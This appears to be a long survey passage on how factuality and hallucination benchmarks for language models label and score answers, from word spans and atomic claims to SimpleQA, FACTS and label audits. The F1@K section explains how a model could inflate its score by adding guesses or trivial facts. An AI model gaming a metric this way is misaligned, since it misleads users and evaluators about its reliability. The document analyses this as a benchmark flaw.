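Benchmarks for search assistants should label both whether an answer is true and whether the documents support it, because users want true answers and the assistant uses documents to find them. If an answer is false but supported, the developer has to find better documents or train the model to question them. If it is false and unsupported, better documents may not help, because the model didn't follow the ones it had. A true but unsupported answer does no immediate harm, but the user can't check it against the cited pages. Models also rank differently on tests of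 memory and tests of source use, so a developer can't infer a model's result on one from its result on the other.

The choice of labeling rule also affects how fair a test is to detectors. Many detectors evaluated on question sets are not given the reference answer. They look for uncertainty in the model that wrote the answer, or for disagreement between several of its answers. Such a detector cannot detect that the reference says "Melbourne" and leaves out Victoria. If the gold labels follow the faithfulness rule, it loses points for passing a true statement, and a detector that just tends to flag long answers may score better.

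## Labelling by word span, claim, sentence or whole answer

Whether annotators check truth or support, benchmark builders have to decide how much text each label covers. This choice can change an error rate from 5% to 100%. *OpenFactCheck* reprints a GPT-3.5 answer about who runs Twitter. The first of its four sentences names Jack Dorsey as the current chief executive. According to the second, he co-founded Twitter in 2006, was chief executive until 2008 and returned in 2015. The other two cover his role at Square, a payments company, and two honours from *Time* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The dataset lists seven claims from the answer and labels two of them "false": that Dorsey is chief executive, and that he served until 2008.

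| Unit | Units with an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 4 of 79 | 5% |
| Claim | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| Sentence | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Whole answer | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The dataset has no marked words for this answer, so the first row assumes an annotator would mark only "Jack Dorsey" in the first sentence and "until 2008" in the second.

The second "false" label is probably a mistake, because Dorsey did step down in 2008 before coming back in 2015. Perhaps the annotator read the claim without the rest of its sentence and took it to mean that he never returned. Correcting this label would halve the first three rates and leave the last at 100%.

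### What each unit records

A span shows where the error is, so an editor can keep the rest of the text and a developer can use the marked words as a training signal, as *SHAM-Bench* points out. But a span doesn't always show what is wrong. The name "Jack Dorsey", for example, is wrong only in its link to the job. Annotators also often disagree about where a span should end.

Labelling each claim identifies the wrong facts and also counts the correct ones. However, splitting the text into claims loses the original wording and the connections between facts. Labelling whole sentences preserves both, but each sentence gets only one label, so the two correct facts in the second Twitter sentence are not counted.

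A label on the whole answer shows whether everything in it is reliable, but not where the problem is or how large it is. In one HaluEval item, a user asked for ten headlines about Chinese facial recognition software. Annotators marked two as false, so the whole answer counted as an error.

Error rates for all four units usually ignore importance, so the claim that answers the question about Twitter counts the same as the one about a newspaper award. Wang and colleagues did record importance for Factcheck-Bench, rating 419 of its 678 claims as most important, 227 as intermediate and 32 as less important.

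### Converting one unit into another

Researchers can turn small units into larger ones with two rules. Under the first, which *SHAM-Bench* uses, a sentence is an error if it overlaps any marked span. Under the second, which TRIVIA+ uses, an answer takes the strictest label among its sentences. If 1 means faithful and 0 means unfaithful, the label for an answer of M sentences is

answer label = min(s₁, s₂, …, s_M)

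With three labels, the usual order of strictness is "refuted", then "not enough information", then "supported". The rules don't work in reverse, because the label on a failed answer doesn't show which sentence failed.

Converting word labels to sentence labels can raise a detector's score, because it no longer has to flag the right words. If a detector flags "2015" in the second Twitter sentence, where the annotator marked "until 2008", it gets no credit at the word level but full credit at the sentence level. The ranking of detectors can also change. On *SHAM-Bench*, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on RAGTruth has the highest word-level F1, 0.518, just ahead of a prompted GPT-5-mini at 0.498. At the sentence level, GPT-5-mini leads by 0.691 to 0.638.

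People who label a whole summary directly may not apply the strictest-label rule. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five open models label each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks, and computed the lowest and the average sentence label for each summary. A three-sentence summary with one bad sentence has a lowest label of 0 and an average of 0.67. If annotators followed the strictest-label rule and the models were accurate enough, the benchmark's labels should correlate better with the lowest label. Instead, they correlated better with the average for all five models on two benchmarks and for three of the five on the other two. Zhang and colleagues conclude that annotators tend to pass summaries that are mostly right.

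However, the two benchmarks with the clearest results are weak evidence about human annotators. HaluEval labels its summaries by how they were made, not by annotators' judgments. The other benchmark consists mostly of short pieces that software cut from model answers. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 54% of the pieces were fragments or unclear.

Their direct check for missed errors is more convincing. Among CNN and Daily Mail summaries that people had labelled faithful, 2% contained a sentence that all five models flagged. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 13 of these sentences and confirmed 10 as errors. One summary said Barcelona were six points ahead, while the article said their manager was six games from the title. Some of the confirmed errors are trivial, such as a leftover "CLICK HERE" link to Manchester United news. But the check probably missed subtler mistakes,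 because all five models had to agree.

Sentence labels can hide errors in the same way. In TofuEval, a set of meeting and interview summaries, all five models flagged an unsupported claim in 13.9% of the sentences that people had labelled faithful. Zhang and colleagues reviewed ten of these sentences and confirmed the error in four. One gave a resolution number as 20-0386 where the source had 21-0386. If the ten are typical, about one in 20 sentences labelled faithful contains an unsupported detail, but the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

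### How errors accumulate with length

Under the strictest-label rule, long answers fail more often than short ones even if their sentences are equally good. If each sentence is correct with probability p, independently of the others, an answer of M sentences is error-free with probability p^M. With p = 0.98, a three-sentence news summary would pass about 94% of the time, a 15-sentence summary of a government report 74%, and a 20-sentence answer 67%.

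Real errors aren't independent, and the share of error-free answers at a given sentence-level score depends heavily on how the errors cluster. If 98% of the sentences in 100 answers of 20 sentences each are correct, 40 of the 2,000 sentences are wrong. Those 40 errors could fall in 40 different answers, leaving 60 error-free, or fill two whole answers, leaving 98 error-free.

False claims cluster strongly within answers in Factcheck-Bench. Its answers average seven checkable claims, and 24% of the claims are false. If errors were independent, only about 15% of seven-claim answers would have no false claims (0.76⁷), but 41 of the 94 answers (44%) had none, and six had more than five. Differences in answer length explain some of this gap.

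Errors cluster partly because some questions are harder than others. Factcheck-Bench exaggerates this effect, because its team deliberately included answers with known mistakes.

An early mistake can also cause later ones. *OpenFactCheck* includes questions that a model must answer with yes or no before explaining, such as whether a number is prime. GPT-4 got most of them wrong and then wrote false explanations to support its answers. It could identify 87% of its own mistakes afterwards, so most of the false explanations came from the wrong first answer rather than from separate gaps in knowledge.

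Splitting text into claims can create another kind of dependence, because one mistake may be counted twice. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that the footballer Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two trophies there. The software extracts one fact for each trophy and attaches "played for Corinthians" to both. To avoid penalising a wrong club twice, the score counts repeated pieces only once.

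### What goes wrong when sentences are split

Splitting an answer into atomic claims lets each fact have its own label, but it also removes the fact from its context, so the claim sometimes no longer names its subject. *OpenFactCheck* notes that FActScore's method can leave pronouns in place, as in "He is a university professor and the CEO of a tech startup company".

A claim can also seem complete and still mislead. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checker might find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and reject the claim, although the original sentence is true.

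Splitting a sentence into short claims can also lose qualifiers. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger use the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." The short claim "France has a population of 64.5 million" drops the date and the exclusion, and either could change the verdict. Keeping everything in one claim preserves the meaning, but a wrong year makes the whole claim false.

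It is also unclear when to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson start with a claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. It divides naturally into one claim per state, but someone could go on to extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Adding three such trivial claims to the Twitter answer would lower its error rate from 29% to 20%.

Existing systems differ widely in how finely they split answers into claims. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran two claim-based fact-checkers, SAFE and VeriScore, on the same long answers. SAFE produced an average of 94 claims per answer and VeriScore 34.

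Splitting text too little can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that its checker sometimes accepted a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

### Repairs

The most common fix is to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, as the annotators did for the claims about Canada. DnDScore, a 2025 method, combines splitting with this kind of rewriting and is designed to add only the details needed to identify the people and things mentioned. Rewriting can also add information that isn't in the original text. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger found that VeriScore sometimes did this, although its claims were the most self-contained of the three systems they compared.

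Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, works in three stages. A language model first removes content that nobody could verify. It then tries to resolve any ambiguity using the question and nearby sentences. Finally, it splits the clarified sentence into claims and puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets show a fact-checker which words weren't stated in the answer.

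When Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on answers from Microsoft's Copilot, a GPT-4o judge found that the source sentences entailed 99% of the claims it extracted. But Claimify discards a whole sentence if it can't resolve an ambiguity in it, so any errors in the clear parts of that sentence go unchecked.

They also propose a test for whether missing context matters. The tester writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, searches for evidence on both versions, and compares the verdicts. The John Smith claim could fail this test, but a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount would probably pass, because searches would lead to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Bush v. Gore*.

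An extracted claim can get the same verdict as its source sentence for the wrong reason. For example, one sentence describes someone called Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, but the claim extracted from it is only that Miller "has been described as an architect". A search could confirm that claim with a page about a different Miller who designs buildings.

*TriQua* scores qualifiers separately. The population of France is one unit, and the date and the exclusion are two more, so an answer with the wrong year loses only one point of three. This is generous, since a population figure given for the wrong year is false.

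On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore. The human scores were shares of atomic claims, which may favour a measure that counts small units.

### The case for whole sentences

Splitting claims doesn't always improve the final verdict. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger also tested short claims that came with evidence. A prompted Qwen3.5-397B reached an F1 of 0.862 when it checked each claim undivided, compared with 0.859 using TriQua and 0.836 using VeriScore. With a smaller model, the gap between undivided claims and TriQua was larger, with F1 scores of 0.876 and 0.835 respectively.

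This is probably because false alarms accumulate just as errors do. If a checker wrongly rejects 3% of true atomic claims, it will reject about 14% of true sentences that contain five of them, assuming its mistakes are independent. Narrower claims may also make better search queries, a possible benefit of splitting that the test left out.

The best unit size may also depend on the model that does the checking, a finding that *CREDENCE* (2026) credits to 2025 work on a system called DyDecomp. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) tested how well models pick out statements that need checking. One model had a balanced accuracy of 78.0% on sentences and 68.2% on atomic facts. The study used sentences as its main unit because splitting them into atomic facts required much more computing.

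ElementCheck combines the two approaches. A model first selects the checkable sentences, replaces pronouns with names and removes opinions. For each sentence, it then lists the pairs of things the sentence links, such as a discoverer and a discovery, and joins the pairs into a graph. If the graph is connected and no two things in it are more than three links apart, a judge model checks the whole sentence against search results.

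Otherwise, the judge checks each pair separately, with the full sentence as context. One refuted pair makes the whole sentence refuted. If the evidence leaves some pairs unresolved, the software rewrites them as fuller claims and searches again. With GPT-4o-mini, about 37% of sentences went through this longer process.

Wang, Du and colleagues built FastFact-Sent, a set of labelled sentences for testing ElementCheck, from 6,953 existing human-labelled claims. Software found the sentence most similar to each claim, and GPT-5.1 judged whether that sentence contained the claim. If not, the software tried the next most similar sentence, up to five times. This matched 5,908 claims to 5,020 sentences in 380 answers. The team discarded the other 1,045 claims (15%).

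ElementCheck had the best average score with each of five underlying models on FastFact-Sent and two scientific datasets. With Qwen3-235B, it scored 65.9%, compared with 54.1% for VeriScore. The score is balanced accuracy multiplied by coverage, the share of labelled sentences that receive a verdict. A claim-based system loses coverage whenever its rewritten claims don't closely match a sentence, so the measure favours systems that work with sentences.

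On the 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck, VeriScore and a third system all covered, ElementCheck and VeriScore were about equally good at separating supported sentences from the rest (73.8% and 74.4%). ElementCheck did better when both also had to separate "refuted" from "not enough information" (57.1% against 51.8%). But DnDScore, given the same sentences as ElementCheck, equalled it with two labels and beat it with three (54.1% against 51.1%), so careful splitting remains competitive.

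The results are also evidence against checking every sentence whole, which identified only 14.6% of refuted sentences with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 25.3% for ElementCheck. Much of ElementCheck's advantage may come from its second search rather than from checking smaller units. In a version without the graph rule, the second search raised balanced accuracy from 55% to 70%. The graph rule adds little, since choosing the same number of sentences at random for pair-by-pair checking gave a balanced accuracy within one percentage point of the rule's.

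A weakness in FastFact-Sent's labels affects all these comparisons. A sentence containing a false claim could still be labelled "supported" if that claim was among the 1,045 discarded. Two people reviewed 500 of the pairings and agreed with GPT-5.1 on 97.4% and 95.2% of them, so a matched claim usually appears in its sentence. But they didn't check whether the matched claims covered everything in the sentence.

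One sentence about endurance sports combines notes on mouth rinses and caffeine. Of the three claims matched to it, one is supported and two lack enough evidence, but none covers the statement that caffeine blocks adenosine receptors. A detector could lose points for correctly finding an error in an uncovered part of a sentence like this.

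## Short factual questions compared with long answers

Benchmark builders can avoid splitting answers into claims by asking models for one fact at a time. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues took this approach in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Their benchmark, SimpleQA, has 4,326 questions, each with a single short answer. For example, models must name the person who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). One person wrote each question and its reference answer, and a second person answered it independently. A question stayed in the set only if the two answers matched and at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. The second condition makes SimpleQA harder than an ordinary sample of factual questions.

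### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

In SimpleQA, a judge model compares each response with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, because a false statement counts as an error even if it is hedged.

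Wei and colleagues report a model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on the questions it attempted, then combine the two in a harmonic mean. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets C right, this simplifies to

F-score = 2C / (N + A)

GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and attempted 99%, for an F-score of 38.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and attempted 65%, for an F-score of 35.0%. The F-scores are close, but GPT-4o answered 60.8% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 36.1% for Claude.

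The F-score also rewards guessing. Under its formula, one more attempt raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For GPT-4o, a guess with a 20% chance of being right would have raised the expected score. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest an alternative that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and −p for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds p/(p + 1), which is 50% for p = 1 and 90% for p = 9.

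### How a penalty changes the ranking

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. The original had many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They also removed questions whose sources disagreed, gave many numerical answers a margin of error, and told the judge model to ignore extra information unless it contradicts the reference answer. Cleaning made the set easier, so they dropped questions that all three of their chosen models could answer. With a search tool, models score almost perfectly, so the benchmark is useful only for testing memory.

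The table shows some of their results from September 2025, in percent. The last two columns show scores for the same answers with Wei and colleagues' penalty applied.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Net score, p = 1 | Net score, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.6 | 11.7 | −31.9 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 52.3 | 7.2 | −36.5 |
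| o3 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 0.7 | 51.9 | 3.9 | −43.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 59.5 | 0.7 | 39.9 | −19.7 | −79.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 | 2.9 | −13.4 |

Claude Opus 4 ranked seventh of 13 models by F-score, but it would rank fourth with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer and first with a penalty of 2. When it answered, it was right about as often as GPT-5 (54.1% and 53.8%). With a penalty of 2, however, a program that declined every question would score 0 and beat all 13 models. The models might have declined more often if the prompt had mentioned a penalty.

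Newer models answer more short factual questions correctly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Prompts can change how often models decline to answer. The research group Epoch AI reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that when it asked the same questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Since August 2026, its prompt has included the line "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asked for a best guess. Among the models it tested again, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI reports plain accuracy, which now mostly measures a model's knowledge, while the F-score also depends on how often the model answers.

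FACTS Parametric also uses plain accuracy as its main score. It has 2,104 questions based on what many users want to know, all with answers in Wikipedia. Cheng and colleagues excluded any question that at least one of five open-weight models could answer. o3 was more accurate than GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%), but GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of questions and o3 declined 1.9%. GPT-5 was therefore right more often when it answered (64.3% against 58.2%) and had the higher F-score.

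### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

The prompt in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tells models to answer only if they are confident, which is the opposite of Epoch AI's prompt. Software wrote the 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience* adds a "partially correct" grade for answers that are accurate but not precise enough, such as "25" when the reference answer for the heating value of coal coke is 24.8.

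The main score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, which is the net score with p = 1. A second measure, the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't fully correct:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

At launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%. But GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly and had a net score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, despite its lower accuracy of 36%. Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero.

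As with HalluScore, a model can keep this rate low by declining questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, so it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly, more than it answered correctly.

In October 2026, a new version of the benchmark removed questions that had become too easy. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page showed Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Artificial Analysis had earlier listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model on the original questions, at 57%. Most models score lower on the new version, so this comparison probably understates the improvement.

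The difference between Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy and its net score implies that it answers about 12% of questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it fails to answer correctly. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%, presumably because it is a very small model that declines most questions.

### Scoring an answer with many claims

A long answer can contain any number of claims, so its score has to account for how much it covers as well as how much is right. FActScore measures only the share of claims that are supported. Its automated version splits the answer into claims and checks each one against a Wikipedia page. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* that this method rejects true claims found only on other pages, as Min and colleagues' human annotators sometimes did.

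SAFE is the automated checker that accompanies LongFact, a set of open-ended prompts on many subjects. It rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, drops irrelevant claims, and by default runs five Google searches for each remaining claim. A judge model then decides whether the results support the claim. Checking one answer this way took Zhao and colleagues about 29 minutes and cost $0.49.

Zhao and colleagues also compared SAFE and FActScore with human labels for 786 claims from biographies. SAFE agreed with the majority label on 84% of claims and FActScore on 70%. Some of this difference comes from the evidence, since the annotators could search the whole internet and FActScore could not. Zhao and colleagues' own method, BAFE, agreed on 89%. It checks Wikipedia first and runs one Google search if that fails.

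VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, then searches the web for evidence. Bang and colleagues use its extraction prompt but check the claims against Wikipedia. Here too, splitting sentences into claims can lose details. In their example, a sentence about the Japanese empress's flag becomes three claims, none of which includes the detail that its chrysanthemum design is smaller than another flag's.

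### F1@K and how to exploit it

As Bang and colleagues point out, a score based only on precision rewards short answers. A model can stop after one safe sentence and get 100%. F1@K adds a target of K supported claims. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, give the formulas, in which S is the number of supported claims and n is the number of all claims:

precision = S / n

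recall@K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K / (precision + recall@K)

If S is 0, F1@K is 0. The table uses a target of K = 64.

| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall@64 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and careful | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Long | 48 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Short answer with 50 guesses added | 34 | 26 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The long answer scores three times as high as the careful one, although it contains twelve unsupported claims to the careful answer's one. This scoring is reasonable if the reader wants a full account, but not if each false claim could do harm.

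The last row shows how a model could exploit the score by adding 50 claims to the careful answer, half of them supported. The score more than doubles, even though the answer now contains 26 unsupported claims. As long as S is no higher than K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (n + K), which has the same form as SimpleQA's F-score. An extra claim therefore raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score, a threshold of 13% for the careful answer.

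Adding obvious facts is safer than guessing. A biography could list the country, continent and century of its subject's birth as separate claims, and each would count towards the target of K supported claims. Once an answer reaches K, recall can't rise, so an extra claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim so far.

The score also depends on how finely the software splits the text. On the long answers mentioned earlier, SAFE extracted 94 claims on average and VeriScore 34. If 80% of the claims were supported in both cases, an answer with these averages would have an F1@64 of 0.89 with SAFE's claims and 0.56 with VeriScore's. Researchers therefore have to adjust K to the method, and scores with different values of K aren't comparable. Bang and colleagues use 32, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use the median number of claims in each dataset.

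FACTS Grounding, by contrast, uses judge models to reject responses that avoid the request, including short answers that the document fully supports. In one example, the user asked for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, and the response said only that it is renewable and clean but has some challenges.

### Why longer answers contain more errors

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and checked them with BAFE. Precision was 94.5% at about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of things other than people, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

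One possible cause is that early mistakes lead to later ones. To test this, Zhao and colleagues put false details into the first sentence of each biography, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue. Precision in the rest of the text hardly changed (91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence). Precision fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several, so they conclude that the main cause is the model running out of facts it has learned well.

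Few later sentences depend on a date of birth, so this experiment may understate how far other mistakes spread. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) describe a model that gave a historical figure the wrong profession and then invented a whole career to match. When they asked about the profession separately, the model gave inconsistent answers, which showed uncertainty about a claim the biography had stated as fact.

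Fan and colleagues turned this into a general test. A model writes a long answer, turns its claims into short questions, and then answers them without seeing the original text. The consistency score is 1 if no short answer contradicts the long one. In biographies, it ranged from 0.68 for a Mistral model to 0.93 for GPT-4o. On LongFact's better-known topics, all five models scored at least 0.91. Because the test measures consistency, a model that repeats the same false claim in both forms still scores 1.

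### The same facts asked both ways

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested whether answers were correct as well as consistent. They chose 600 Wikipedia topics, half popular and half obscure, and wrote five one-fact questions for each with a language model's help. They also wrote one longer request for all five facts. Sixteen small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, answered both versions, and a judge model checked each fact against the same reference answer in both.

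Almost all the models were more accurate on the separate questions than in long answers. For nearly every model, the short and long answers were both right or both wrong on 73% to 78% of facts. Much of this agreement would happen by chance. If a model got 45% of facts right in short form and 40% in long form, independent results would match 51% of the time. A match rate of 75% would then give a kappa of about 0.49, so whether a model gets a fact right in a short answer predicts only moderately well whether it gets the same fact right in a long one.

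Some of the mismatches are probably grading errors. The judge disagreed with a human annotator on 8.0% of the short answers and 5.2% of the long ones. If these disagreements were independent mistakes by the judge, even a perfectly consistent model would appear inconsistent on about 12% of facts, which is around half the observed mismatch rate.

Accuracy also fell with each fact in the longer request, from 51.3% for the first to 30.1% for the fifth. Position may not be the only cause, since the model that wrote the questions may have put better-known facts first. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that models were right 57% of the time after four correct answers in a row, but only 24% after three wrong ones. They describe this as momentum, but familiarity with the topic could produce the same pattern, since a model that knows four facts about a popular topic will probably know the fifth.

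Bang and colleagues found that model rankings can change between short and long answers. Their two tests use different questions, but both check answers against Wikipedia.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions declined | 56.8% | 4.1% |
| Short answers wrong, when attempted | 26.8% | 45.2% |
| Short questions answered correctly, of all | 31.6% | 52.6% |
| Long requests declined | 8.9% | 0.1% |
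| Claims supported in long answers | 56.9% | 71.0% |

Llama looks more reliable than GPT-4o on the short questions each model attempted, but GPT-4o was much more precise in long answers. Llama declined most of the short questions, presumably including many of the hardest, but rarely declined long requests. GPT-4o also ranks above Llama in accuracy on all short questions. Across all 13 models, however, neither short-question measure predicts the long-answer ranking very well. The rank correlation with long-answer precision (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) is about 0.6 for errors on attempted questions and 0.5 for accuracy on all questions.

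### The FACTS results

The December 2025 FACTS results include newer models and show larger differences. They cover Grounding, which requires long answers, Parametric, which requires short ones, and Search, which requires short answers found with a search tool. The table gives accuracy in percent for nine of the 15 models.

| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
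| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.9 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 | 64.6 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost twice as high as o3 on Grounding, while o3 scored almost twice as high on Parametric. The rank correlation between the two tests across all 15 models is only about 0.3, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

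This comparison can't show the effect of length alone, because the two benchmarks also check answers against different references. Parametric tests factual correctness and Grounding tests faithfulness, so a model that adds true facts from memory loses points only on Grounding. The scoring rules also differ, since one unsupported claim fails a whole Grounding response, and a model can lose Parametric points just by declining to answer. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the Parametric questions but was right on about half of the rest.

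The Search results suggest that o3's low Grounding score doesn't come from a general inability to use sources. With a search tool and short answers, o3 scored 74.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.0%. But Search gives credit for a correct final answer even if the model relied on its memory, so it doesn't test whether o3 can keep strictly to a source.

The Grounding judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, may also account for part of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded its own responses, and Cheng and colleagues average the two judges' verdicts to limit this kind of bias. The judges were right on 76% and 72% of 320 responses with human labels. To isolate the effect of length, testers would need to ask for the same facts from the same documents in both short and long answers and apply the same rule to each claim.

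## How often the human labels are wrong or disputed

Testers score both detectors and judge models against human labels, so a wrong label can lower a good detector's score. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) searched 14 benchmarks for wrong labels. Eleven of these benchmarks come from an enlarged version of LLM-AggreFact that includes RAGTruth. The other three cover scientific claims, claims that need several documents, and claims about complex material such as tables.

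Before the search, a language model read each statement without its document and discarded those that seemed unverifiable or ambiguous, about 42% of the candidates. Software dropped another 3% that nearly copied the document. Seo and colleagues also balanced the supported and unsupported labels, which left 1,749 cases.

The filter tended to reject sentences taken from longer answers, so the 42% is not an estimate of how many labels are ambiguous. In a separate trial with 100 statements from each benchmark, it kept 94 from REVEAL but only 15 from RAGTruth. One rejected RAGTruth sentence gives a rating of 4.0 stars without naming the business, but RAGTruth's annotators saw the whole response and would have known which business it meant.

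Four models then labelled the 1,749 cases and generated an explanation for each label. In about 40% of cases, at least one model's label differed from the human one. A fifth model checked whether each explanation was complete, matched the label and had sound steps. Only 344 cases passed all three checks.

Five authors inspected these cases, with two assigned to each. They read the model's explanation and judged whether its reasoning was correct and whether anything in it was debatable. A case counted as mislabelled if both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, and as a model error if both found the reasoning wrong and nothing debatable. All other cases counted as ambiguous. The two annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of cases, so the team reviewed the disagreements to correct slips.

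| Result | Cases | Share of the 344 inspected | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| Model error | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

Mislabelled and ambiguous cases together make up 16% of the collection. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original benchmarks, because they filtered and balanced the data and did not read most of the cases.

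### Four kinds of ambiguity

| Kind | Share of ambiguous cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document calls a photographer "Richardson", and the statement is about Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A betting company calls its offensive tweet a joke and says it meant no offence, and the statement says it apologised |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The document lists the phonetic symbol ɲ among a language's consonants, and the statement says the language has the Spanish ñ |
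| Numerical | 10.1% | The document gives the average American man's weight as 197.9 pounds, and the statement says around 198 |

The remaining 2.5% fit none of these groups.

Clearer instructions would settle some of these cases. Annotators following the TRIVIA+ guidelines, which tell them to reject "Pete Docter" when the source says only "Docter", would presumably reject "Terry" too. Those following FaithBench's guidelines would probably accept it, as they accept "Joe" for President Biden. Such disputes come from differing rules, a mismatch that Valjakka and colleagues also found behind many apparent errors in automatic labels. The tweet is different because two careful people with the same instructions could still disagree about whether the company apologised.

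### The effect on rankings

Seo and colleagues corrected the mislabelled cases, removed the ambiguous ones and rescored nine detectors. The table shows the top five by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the supported and unsupported classes. MiniCheck is a small model fine-tuned for this task, and the others are larger general-purpose models that received only a prompt.

| Detector | Original labels | Corrected labels, ambiguous cases removed |
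|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

MiniCheck fell three places, but the change in its score relative to o1 is more informative. It went from 0.7 points ahead of o1, a gap that could easily be chance, to 4.2 points behind. MiniCheck is still almost level with R1-Llama.

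The ambiguous cases explain part of the change. On those cases alone, scored against their original labels, MiniCheck reached 30.9 and o1 reached 9.4, so removing them raised o1's score more. Both scores are far below what guessing would achieve. Seo and colleagues suggest that this is because benchmarks label ambiguous cases differently, but the way the cases were selected must also contribute. A case entered the set only if a model had disagreed with its label, and similar models will often disagree with the same labels.

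### What an audit of disputed labels misses

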